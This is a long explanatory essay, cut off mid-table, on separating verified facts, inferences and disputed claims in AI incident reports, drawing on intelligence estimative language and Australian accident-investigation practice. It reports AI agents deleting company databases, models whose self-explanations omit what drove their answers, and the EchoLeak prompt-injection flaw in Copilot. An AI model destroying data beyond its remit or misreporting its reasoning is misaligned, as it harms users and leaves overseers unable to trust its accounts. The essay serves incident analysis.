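# Stating confidence levels in AI incident reports and postmortems

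## What incident reports claim and how confidence is stated

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm. The company that runs the system, an outside investigator, a victim or a regulator may write one. A postmortem is a report in which an organisation explains the causes of a failure and lists the fixes. Both tend to mix claims taken from records, claims the writer inferred, and claims another party denies. A reader who can't tell these apart may fix the wrong fault or blame the wrong person.

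### An invented incident

Suppose an online shop for kitchen equipment answers support requests with an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate other software. One afternoon customer records vanish, and the shop publishes this report:

> On 3 March at 14:02 our support agent sent a delete command, and 4,180 customer records disappeared. A customer had asked it to close a duplicate account, and it misread this as a request to remove all duplicates. The agent confirmed this when we asked. We found no sign that it changed any other records. We restored everything from backup by 18:30, and no customer lost data. One restaurant says that 60 of its orders are still missing.

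The sentences all have the same tone, but the evidence behind them differs. The opening sentence looks like a **verified fact**, which is a claim that somebody checked directly against a record or observation that readers know about. The shop took the time and the count from its database log but doesn't mention the log, so readers have to trust the shop. Adding "according to the database's own log" would fix this.

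The shop's claim that the agent "misread" the request is an **inference**, a claim that goes beyond the records and depends on reasoning or assumptions. The log contains the customer's message and the delete command, and the shop inferred a misreading to explain how one led to the other. Other explanations would also fit the log. For example, the agent may have understood the message, but the tool that looks up accounts may have returned the wrong list.

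"No customer lost data" is a **disputed claim** because an identifiable party with relevant knowledge denies it. The label identifies who disagrees but doesn't show who is right. Suppose the restaurant has confirmation emails for 60 orders from the morning of 3 March, and the shop's backup dates from midnight. Both sides' claims are disputed, but the restaurant's is much better supported. A claim can also be both verified and disputed, if somebody denies what the log plainly contains, so a careful report may need to apply two of the three labels to one sentence.

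That a log contains one delete command is a verified fact once somebody has looked, but that the agent sent only one is an inference, because it assumes that the log covered every route to the database and that nothing altered it afterwards. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents. They warn of inconsistent clocks and mismatched data across systems running in parallel, and they treat the completeness of such reports as an open research problem.

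A correct timestamp can still mislead if nobody has defined the event it marks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that an incident's "end date" could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped. The shop's incident ended at 18:30 under the first definition but is still going on under the second, because the harm to the restaurant hasn't stopped.

### What an agent's own explanation is worth

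The shop's third sentence, that the agent "confirmed" the misreading, is the most likely to mislead people. The shop can verify that the agent produced certain text when asked, but it can only infer whether that text describes the cause of the deletion.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and called the reply a "written confession". In the reply as Gizmodo printed it, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, and that it had not read the documentation of Railway, the company hosting the database. An investigator could check the agent's activity log to see whether it ever opened the documentation,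 but could not use the log to settle in the same way whether the agent "decided" to delete the data in order to fix a login problem.

Experiments give reason for caution about a model's account of its own reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects studies in which a model's stated reasoning left out what had driven its answer. In one, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of that rough size, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying digits. All of these are older models, and the paper notes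 a criticism that hint tests can overstate the problem.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own behavior do, on average, help others predict what the models will do. However, about 7% of the explanations from frontier models led every predictor in the experiment to the wrong answer. Such explanations are therefore decent leads for an investigation but poor grounds for stating a cause in a published report.

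Investigators can learn more from the lead by testing it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation directly. The researchers instead change the prompt and run the model again. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, replaced them with "a" and "b", and saw the error in 1 of 30 runs.

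The shop could likewise replay the conversation in a copy of its system, both as it happened and with the customer's message reworded to rule out the misreading. If the deletions nearly stopped with the new wording, the shop would have a verified fact about the reruns and a much stronger inference about 3 March. It would still be an inference, because conditions that afternoon may have differed from those in the copy.

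### Likelihood and confidence

After labeling a claim an inference, the writer still needs two scales to describe how good the inference is. **Likelihood** is how probable the writer thinks the claim is. A **confidence level**, usually high, moderate or low, rates the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. US intelligence agencies express likelihood in estimative language, a fixed set of words such as "likely", each tied to a range of probabilities, and they state confidence separately.

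Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use an example to show why one scale can't convey both how likely something is and how sound the reasoning behind the estimate is. An analyst who puts a candidate's chance of winning an election at 50% may have studied the race rigorously and found it even, or may not have studied it and have no reason to favour either side. Estimates can also differ when the reasoning behind them is equally sound, as with the chances of drawing a black card, a diamond or an ace from a shuffled deck.

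Suppose two engineers each think the shop's claim about the misreading is 70% likely to be true. The first has not opened the logs and is relying on experience with ambiguous requests. The second has read the whole session, replayed it many times, and found that a faulty account lookup can occasionally produce the same deletion. A single new record, such as the list of accounts that the lookup tool returned, could move the first engineer's estimate to 5% or 99%, but it would probably move the second's much less.

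*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that the most useful thing a confidence rating can convey is how far the estimate might shift as new information comes in. This helps the shop decide whether to act now or wait a day for the tool records. Friedman and Zeckhauser's other paper splits confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and this responsiveness to new information. They object to simply counting sources, since one decisive source can be enough. "Moderate confidence" alone doesn't show which of these components is weak, so a sentence giving the reason is often more useful than the label.

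**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a writer gives 80% to a hundred claims and about eighty prove true, the writer is well calibrated at that level. One report can't establish this, because even a well-calibrated writer's 80% claims should be false about a fifth of the time. Measuring calibration takes many claims and a way to find out whether each is true, which may never be possible for claims about causes. A writer can also be well calibrated while knowing very little about the incident. Suppose an engineer is asked how likely it is that a misread request caused a deletion. If the engineer always answers with the historical share of deletions caused that way, the answers could be perfectly calibrated even if the engineer never reads the logs.

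### Negative findings

"We found no sign that it changed any other records" is a **negative finding**, a statement that no evidence of something turned up. Its weight depends on how likely the search was to find other changes if there were any, which the sentence doesn't state. Say the shop thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of other changes. If its search would catch such changes 90% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 2%. If the search would catch them 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

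*Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three", which applies when a search covered only a sample. If an event does not occur in *n* reports, a 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. The rule works because the chance that *n* randomly chosen records all look fine, when a share *p* of all records is damaged, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the shop examined 300 of its 50,000 surviving records and found no damage, as many as 1%, or 500 records, could still be damaged. The bound also assumes that the sample was random and that the check would have revealed any damage.

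The medical review *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* adopts a rule that would suit incident reports. Under this rule, the only negative claim a search can support is "not identified by our search", and the claim must include the date of the search.

In the PocketOS incident, Crane wrote that three months of reservations were "gone", then confirmed two days after the deletion that the data was back. Abdelwahab explains Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface, but Railway held separate disaster backups offsite. Crane could have written "We can see no backups", which would have been true throughout. Abdelwahab's post is less careful about the agent, which it says "decided that deletion was a reasonable step". Railway had a record of the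 deletion request, but the post offers no evidence of why the agent made it.

### Who writes the report, and for whom

The party with the most to lose often writes the incident report. The public AI Incident Database invites responses from the companies allegedly responsible and expects them to cover what happened, why, and what they have done about it. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* includes as an example a statement by Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company wrote that its robots had covered more than 25,000 miles "without any reported incidents". The weight of that negative finding depends on how many people would have reported a bump. The database's criticism is that the company gave few details on preventing a repeat.

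Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests taking reports from people and firms that deal with somebody else's agent, and notes that companies may hold back for fear of damaging their reputations. In the invented case, the restaurant is one of these outsiders and knows something that the shop's logs don't contain.

Readers want different things from an incident report. Engineers want causes, and they can use uncertain ones. If the misreading is 70% likely to be the cause, it makes sense to fix both the instructions and the lookup tool. Victims want to know the extent of the harm, and "4,180 records" is little help to a customer who needs to know whether theirs was among them. Regulators want to know who was responsible, which depends on who allowed the agent to delete records and whether anyone had to approve the command. Responsibility calls for a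 higher standard of proof. Friedman and Zeckhauser draw a comparison with criminal juries, which should convict only if guilt seems very likely and the evidence is solid. Some engineering teams write blameless postmortems, which examine the conditions people worked under rather than personal fault, and a regulator may find too little in them about who was responsible.

There is no agreement on which of these readers should come first. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the precise goal of incident reporting is undefined and could be to document the event, reproduce it or assess liability. They add that when people and agents interact, there may be "no single truth" about what happened. That seems right for how the parties experience an event, but much less so for facts that can be checked, such as whether a database contains 60 orders.

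### The evidence an AI agent leaves

How much anyone can verify depends on what the system recorded and who kept it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the useful evidence into three groups, which look like this for the shop:

| Evidence | What it includes | What it could settle for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside information the model received, its written reasoning, its actions, timestamps | Whether the customer's message was ambiguous, and what the agent did next |
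| System details | Exact model version, settings, records of recent changes | Whether an update came shortly before the deletion, and how to rerun the event |
| Tool records | Permissions, commands, replies, errors, the state of the data before and after | Whether the lookup returned the wrong accounts, and which records the agent touched |

Ezell and colleagues use this evidence to test rival explanations. Some concern the system itself, such as its training or standing instructions, and others concern its surroundings, such as a faulty tool. A third group covers what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. The term refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. The same clarification would also help readers interpret the word "misread" in the shop's report.

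For security incidents, Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, on whose behalf it acted, and which tools it used, as opposed to merely having available. They distinguish the autonomy the designers intended from the autonomy the agent had in practice. A regulator would care a great deal about that difference if the shop's rules required a human to approve every deletion and nobody did.

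Much of the evidence about an incident never reaches outside readers. Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that these databases lack the kind of investigative system that aviation has. Developers have the system details, while users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent.

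Evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates, or never stored. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a slow compromise may go unnoticed for longer than that, and that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation.

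Ezell and colleagues applied their method to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose confidential data to outsiders. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public record doesn't show whether Copilot failed to tell an outsider's instructions from the user's, or recognised the difference and complied anyway. The two faults could require different repairs. To determine which occurred, and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces and the history of changes to Copilot's defences. The public advisories contained none of these.

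## How US intelligence separates likelihood from confidence

US intelligence agencies have argued since the early 1950s about how to word uncertain claims. They eventually agreed on a scale for likelihood, which writers of incident reports could adopt with little change. They also added a scale for confidence, but decades later they still disagreed about what it measures.

### Kent's airfield and the "serious possibility"

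Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) draws on his almost fourteen years of producing estimates at the CIA. It opens with an officer presenting photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer says there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a 10,000-foot runway. The officer adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and that it is "possible" the country will lengthen the runways and make the field part of its network of strategic bases.

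The airfield's existence is a verified fact, since the crew knew the aircraft's position and the camera recorded what was there. The claim that it is military is an inference from strong circumstantial evidence: every aircraft on the field is military, and the support area looks like those at known military bases. Kent thinks this evidence goes about 90% of the way to proof. The officer has almost no evidence about the longer runways, and there may be none to find yet, because the country's leaders may not have decided whether to build them. Another flight could settle whether the field is military, but it could not settle what the leaders will decide. Similarly, in the case of the online shop whose AI agent deleted customer records, the tool's records could settle whether it returned the wrong accounts, but not whether the agent will delete customers again next month.

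Kent became interested in wording because of an estimate from March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent found this more disturbing than the official's misreading, because colleagues had agreed on a sentence while meaning very different things by it, and this was already the twenty-ninth estimate in the series.

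A team reviewing an AI incident can also easily agree on wording without agreeing on likelihood. Three engineers who approve the sentence "a misreading may well have caused the deletion" may each have a different probability in mind. Asking each of them for a number before anyone discusses the wording would show whether they agree.

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to match words to odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases a number, but soon decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five ranges. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate. They allowed it no modifiers, which ruled out "barely possible" and "serious possibility".

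Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for cases where the evidence didn't justify "probably". Kent thought this was fudging, because it let writers hint at odds without committing to any. But he conceded that many readers are poets too and won't notice a writer's careful choice between "probable" and "almost certain". Some had wanted the chart included in every estimate, but it never was.

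Some of Kent's smaller complaints also apply to postmortems. Writers who use "apparently" or "suggests" hide who is making the judgment and seldom give the evidence. "Reportedly" has no weight on its own, since reports range from almost certain truth to nonsense. "We believe it likely" contains two hedges, and if each means 75%, the phrase literally means 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Hardly any writer means that, so Kent would ignore "we believe" and take the odds from "likely".

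### How confidence became a second scale

Kent's essay doesn't use confidence levels. Marchio, a longtime evaluator of intelligence analysis, traces an early use of "confidence" to a 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics, where it meant something like a margin of error (*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, 2026).

In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency had its analysts try giving a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that most of them liked the percentages but showed "little enthusiasm" for the letters, which the agency dropped that summer. Because only 17% of the readers replied, the survey is weak evidence about the readership as a whole, and it covered what readers liked rather than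 what they understood. The percentages lasted at least another year. Their main supporters then left office, and some analysts complained that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was.

The present system grew out of a failed estimate from October 2002, in which the agencies judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The search after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, point out that the estimate gave no likelihood for this judgment. Its summary opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main conclusions, while doubts about the evidence for a nuclear programme got two paragraphs in a box at the end. The estimate did include confidence levels, but it didn't explain what they meant, and they didn't prevent the failure. An official commission found in 2005, in its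 study of Iraq and in others, that analysts had not adequately stated the assumptions beneath their most critical judgments.

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004. It required evaluators to check, among other things, whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty or confidence. The following year the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, began printing a page of definitions:

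- High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or too fragmentary for solid inferences, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

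Mark Lowenthal, the official who had asked for the page, considered it an intellectual success but wondered whether policymakers ever read it.

Analysts mixed the two scales despite the definitions. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 uses of "confidence" in the main judgments of a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, and found no judgment with both a likelihood and a confidence level. The analysts seem to have used confidence for events that had already happened, such as a halt in Iran's weapons work, and likelihood for the future. They had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted the work, so readers could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

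Incident reports mostly describe past events, so their writers could easily make the same mistake. The sentence "We have high confidence that the agent misread the request" leaves out how likely the misreading is, even though it sounds complete.

### What Directive 203 requires

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets their common rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of two equivalent sets of terms. The table compares these sets with Kent's five ranges.

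| Probability | Terms in Directive 203 | Nearest term and range in Kent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance / remote | Almost certainly not, 2–12% |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | None |
| 20–45% | Unlikely / improbable | Probably not, 20–40% |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | Chances about even, 40–60% |
| 55–80% | Likely / probable | Probable, 63–87% |
| 80–95% | Very likely / highly probable | None |
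| 95–99% | Almost certain / nearly certain | Almost certain, 87–99% |

The same phrase can mean different probabilities on the two scales. Kent accepted "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but under the directive it can mean as little as 80%. A report that uses these terms therefore has to give their ranges as well.

The directive has no term for probabilities below 1%. Friedman and Zeckhauser objected that "remote" on an earlier scale could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and that the difference matters a great deal when the event would be a disaster. A company that tells a hospital there is "almost no chance" that its AI system exposed patient records should give a number if it has one.

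Under the directive, analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, had introduced this separation for the most senior readers in 2013 after they complained of confusion. Analysts may base their confidence on their logic, the quantity and quality of their sources, and their understanding of the topic, but the directive doesn't define what makes confidence high, moderate or low.

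ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, analysts must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must also explain why they are uncertain, for instance because their information is old or sparse, and assess plausible alternatives. Where appropriate, they should name indicators that would change their judgments.

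Under these rules, the shop's claim that the agent misread a customer's request might become:

> The agent probably misread the customer's request. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because we have the full session but not the list of accounts the lookup tool returned. We assume the tool worked normally that afternoon. If it returned the wrong accounts, the agent may have understood the request correctly.

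The original sentence left the assumption about the tool unstated. In the new version, an engineer can see which record to look for and what that record might change.

Analysts may not follow the scale closely in practice. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The piece proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. Most of the directive's bands are wider than that, and "likely" alone covers 25 points. The piece is more persuasive when it argues that analysts spend time debating "likely" versus "very likely" when the reader only needs to know that something is likely.

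ODNI reapproved the directive in June 2023. The amendments since 2015 deal with training and the official who hears analysts' complaints. They did not change the seven bands or the rule that likelihood and confidence go in separate sentences. In September 2025, according to Marchio, ODNI was considering another revision, with the expression of uncertainty as a major element. One idea was to use colour and shading to show how uncertain a judgment is. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports.

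ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026, under a notice that all intelligence policies were under review "for compliance with Executive direction". This is good evidence that the directive still existed, but the list has no revision dates, so it doesn't show whether the wording had changed.

### The trouble with "moderate"

In June 2024 ODNI released a paper by the National Intelligence University, based on information up to April 2019. The paper concludes that years of revised guidance had neither clearly defined confidence levels nor shown that they give readers an accurate idea of the uncertainty. Most agencies used the same three levels, but they still disagreed about the criteria after the 2015 rule on separate sentences. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and kind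 of assumptions analysts had made, the difficulty of the question, or the possibility of deception. Two agencies could therefore choose different levels based on the same evidence while each followed its own rules.

The paper also mentions "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". It gives no count, so this is best read as an informed impression from insiders. If it is right, readers learn very little from the label, because they could have guessed it. The paper doesn't explain the default, but incentives may be part of the reason. A writer who chooses "high" will look bad if the judgment proves wrong, and one who chooses "low" may have to explain why the judgment is worth publishing. Companies that write about their own failures would have similar reasons to choose "moderate".

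The paper offers the agencies four options:

- **Reinforce** the levels by agreeing on definitions and testing them in a trial that is allowed to fail.
- **Refine** the concept itself. The levels borrow from statistics, where formulas support them, and those formulas got lost when analysts turned the levels into a verbal rating.
- **Replace** the levels with some other way of expressing uncertainty.
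- **Do nothing.**

The paper leaves the choice to its readers but suggests that the concept is at fault, in which case better guidance alone would not be enough.

In the agencies' older system for rating sources, two scales can end up measuring the same thing. Army collectors give each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for its content. As Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, the number depends on whether other sources confirm the report and whether it fits what is already known, so the letter and the number both rate how likely the report is to be true. Neither shows how much the report would matter if it were true. A surprising report gets a poor rating even though it could change the overall assessment most. In the shop's case, a restaurant's complaint about 60 missing orders would get a lower rating because it contradicts the company's own account.

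### Is "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsense?

The university's paper supports its doubts with an example about two fictional countries. It accepts as plausible that analysts could say with moderate confidence that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". But it calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade, because the factors that determine one rating are equally important for the other.

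The paper is right about this example. Countries seldom invade each other on any given day, so an analyst would need strong evidence about Sylvania to reach 95%. Low confidence means the evidence is poor. Suppose the forecast depends on one informant. If the informant is reliable, an invasion is 99% likely, and if not, it is 10% likely. An analyst who thinks there is a 70% chance that the informant is reliable should put the probability of invasion at 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 72%. That is "likely", well short of "almost certain". An analyst who writes "almost certainly" and then "low confidence" has probably left the doubts about the informant out of the likelihood and tried to make up for it with the confidence level.

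Mathematics also limits how unstable a very high probability can be. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If today's figure is 97%, the chance that new evidence will lower it to 50% or below is at most 6%, because 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 100% = 97%. An estimate of 50%, by contrast, could go to 0% or 100% tomorrow, with an equal chance of each.

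But the paper's claim doesn't hold as a general rule. An analyst with no sources in Sylvania could reasonably forecast that "Sylvania almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow", simply because invasions are rare. The analyst's confidence would be low under the National Intelligence Council's definition, because there is hardly any information about Sylvania itself and one photograph of tanks at the border could overturn the estimate. Such photographs are also rare, so the forecast stays within the mathematical limit. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a similar example of a 10% chance that Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013, held with low confidence because it rested on speculation about technical problems. This is the same as a 90% chance that Iran would not have enough.

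Claims of this kind are natural on the first day of an incident. For example, a report might say "The agent almost certainly did not act on an outsider's instructions" based only on how rarely that has happened before. Adding "low confidence" would warn readers that nobody has checked this case, but "we have not opened the logs yet" would be a better warning.

The best argument for two scales is still that confidence can show how far new information might move an estimate. This argument is strongest in the middle of the range, where the mathematical limit hardly applies. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine analysts in spring 2012 who give even odds that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will lose power that year. If those odds rest on very little evidence, one more report could change them a lot, and a policymaker who can wait probably should.

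This is a weaker argument for using the words "high", "moderate" and "low", because a sentence like "new reports could reverse this estimate within days" would give the policymaker the same warning.

### What carries over to incident reports

The likelihood scale may work even better for incidents than for intelligence, because the truth about an incident sometimes comes out later, for example when a supplier finds missing records. ODNI notes that clear wording lets readers check a judgment's accuracy once the necessary information is available. A company that used the seven bands for a few years could count how many of its "likely" claims turned out to be true.

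Anyone scoring these estimates would have to choose the method carefully. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that counting correct answers rewards false certainty. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent misread the request and a 40% chance that the lookup tool failed. If the writer names only the misreading and gets a point for being right, the expected score is 0.6. If the writer reports both probabilities and is scored by the probability given to the true cause, the expected score is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A common remedy is to score the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. Stating 60% for the misreading then gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while claiming 100% gives 0.40.

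Friedman and Zeckhauser also recommend giving a probability for every serious possibility, as a 1990 estimate did for four scenarios for the Soviet Union's next year. This needs some adjustment for incidents, because contributing factors often occur together. The customer's message may have been ambiguous, the lookup tool may have been faulty, and the shop may have let the agent delete records without approval. Each of these needs its own likelihood, and the total can be well over 100%, unlike the total for scenarios that exclude one another.

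The duty to explain changed judgments applies directly to incident reports, which often go through several versions. A company that replaces one stated cause with another should say what new evidence or reasoning led to the change.

Confidence levels carry over less well to AI incident reports, because intelligence analysts and companies lack evidence for different reasons. Foreign governments hide their secrets, so an analyst may be unable to improve on "low confidence". A company that runs an AI agent often holds the relevant logs. If it reports low confidence, readers will want to know whether the records never existed, somebody deleted them, another firm has them, or the company hasn't read them yet. Intelligence agencies must also keep many sources secret, and a confidence level gives readers some idea of the evidence they can't see. A company can often publish the relevant lines of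 the log instead.

The directive is a poor guide to assigning responsibility. ODNI excludes purely law enforcement information from it, and its rules are written for analysts who are independent of the people they write about. A company reporting on its own agent isn't independent. "Likely" also starts at 55%, far below the standard of proof needed to assign blame.

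## How Australian accident investigators state the probability of a cause

Accident investigations resemble AI incident reports more than most intelligence estimates do, because the event is over and the main uncertainty is why it happened. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which is independent of operators and regulators, investigates accidents involving aircraft, ships and trains to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. Its investigators may list something as contributing to an accident only if they think the causal connection is at least 66% likely.

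### Where the facts and the inferences go

The bureau separates facts from inferences mainly by putting them in different parts of the report. After a summary, the ATSB's *About investigation reports* lists these main parts:

- **The occurrence** describes the sequence of events, the injuries and the damage.
- **Context** gives the evidence readers need in order to follow the analysis.
- **Safety analysis** explains how the evidence justifies the findings.
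- **Findings** lists the conclusions.

For the online shop whose AI agent deleted customer records, the report would describe the delete command at 14:02 in the occurrence section and the agent's permissions in the context section. The argument that the agent misread a customer's request would not appear until the analysis.

The bureau may also publish a preliminary report, usually one to four months after an accident, with early facts and the questions investigators are still working on. A company under pressure to publish quickly could do the same and address the cause in a later report.

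The reports don't completely separate facts from inferences, however. Investigators often have to work out how fast an aircraft was going when it crashed, who was flying it, or whether a witness saw the impact. The bureau calls these conclusions "intermediate findings" and puts some of them in the factual sections. A speed calculated from radar data is an inference even in a factual section, so a company that copies this layout should also give the source of each statement in the factual part.

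Disputed claims are harder to find in this layout. The bureau sends a draft to the parties involved, who can challenge its facts. It then marks each comment as noted, accepted, partly accepted or rejected, and gives a written reason. An Australian Senate committee objected in *The ATSB's accident investigation processes*, a chapter of a 2013 report, that the law doesn't make this process transparent. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling why the bureau accepted one correction and rejected another.

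### What counts as a contributing factor

The current definition, in the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, begins with a "safety factor", which is an event or condition that increases risk. A safety factor is a **contributing factor** if, without it, at least one of these statements would probably be true:

- The accident would not have happened.
- The harm would not have happened or would have been less serious.
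- Another contributing factor would not have happened or existed.

Michael Walker and Kym Bills explain the reasoning in the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008). Requiring a factor to increase risk rules out coincidences. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late, the train leaves late, and it collides with a bus at a level crossing. A punctual train would have missed the bus, but leaving ten minutes late isn't dangerous in itself, so the lateness doesn't count. The factor must also have a meaningful connection to the accident. A crew that takes off in a 25-knot crosswind despite a 20-knot limit is taking a risk, but the crosswind doesn't explain why the aircraft hit objects that maintenance workers had left on the runway.

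Investigators apply two tests to each possible factor. The **test for existence** is whether the event or condition was present. Investigators look for direct observations, symptoms and likely sources, and note any expected signs that are missing. If toxic fumes had filled a cabin, for example, they would expect evidence of coughing. The **test for influence** is whether the factor affected the accident, its consequences or another contributing factor. Investigators check whether it was present at the right time and place, whether it was strong enough, and whether something else could explain the problem. They also check whether the problem stopped once the factor was gone, as when an erratic navigation instrument recovers after somebody switches off an electronic device.

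The ATSB warns investigators about circular arguments. If their only evidence of poor training is that somebody lacked knowledge, they can't also use poor training as the only evidence of the lack of knowledge. The shop's report comes close to this mistake because it infers a misreading largely from the deletion and then uses the misreading to explain the deletion. To pass the test for existence, the shop would need other evidence that the agent misread the message.

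Every key finding must have an evidence table, in which investigators list each relevant item, note its strengths and weaknesses, and rate its effect on the proposed finding. They have to include the items that count against it. Suppose the shop has rerun the conversation in a copy of its system. Its table for the claim that the agent misread the request might look like this:

| Evidence | Strengths and weaknesses | Effect on the claim |
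|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a command that deleted 4,180 records | Comes from the database log, but a wrong list of accounts could have led to the same command | None |
| The agent later wrote that it had misread the request | The shop asked for an explanation after the event, and the answer may not describe the cause | Unsure |
| Clearer wording nearly stopped the deletions in the copy | The copy may differ from the system as it was on 3 March | Supports |
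| The agent had handled 200 similarly worded requests correctly | Some of those customers may have had no duplicate accounts | Opposes |

The bureau keeps its evidence tables internal and writes their contents up in the analysis section. A company could simply publish the table.

### Factors that matter without a proven effect

If a factor passes the test for existence but not the test for influence, the bureau lists it under **other factors that increased risk**, provided it is still important for safety. For example, when a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the captain was probably moderately tired, but the investigators did not conclude that this contributed. The category allows investigators to report the tiredness without presenting it as a cause.

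The bureau doesn't treat these factors as less important than contributing factors. It judges importance by the risk to future operations, and an investigation may uncover a dangerous condition that played no part in the accident. If the shop's agent also had permission to delete payment records but never used it, the shop should still report and fix this.

A weakness of this category is that, by the ATSB's own definition, it covers both factors that probably did not contribute and factors for which the evidence was too thin to decide. The unused permission is in the first group. A known bug in the shop's account lookup tool would be in the second if nobody can establish whether it occurred that afternoon. Readers can't tell from the heading alone whether investigators ruled a factor out or couldn't decide, so an AI incident report would do better to use two headings.

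The bureau's remaining category, **other findings**, can include possible scenarios that investigators couldn't confirm, events that "saved the day", and anything that limited the investigation. The shop could use it to report that nobody had kept the lookup tool's records.

### The same words on two scales

The bureau took its probability words from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The table compares them with the bands that US intelligence analysts use under Directive 203.

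| Term | ATSB and IPCC | US intelligence | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
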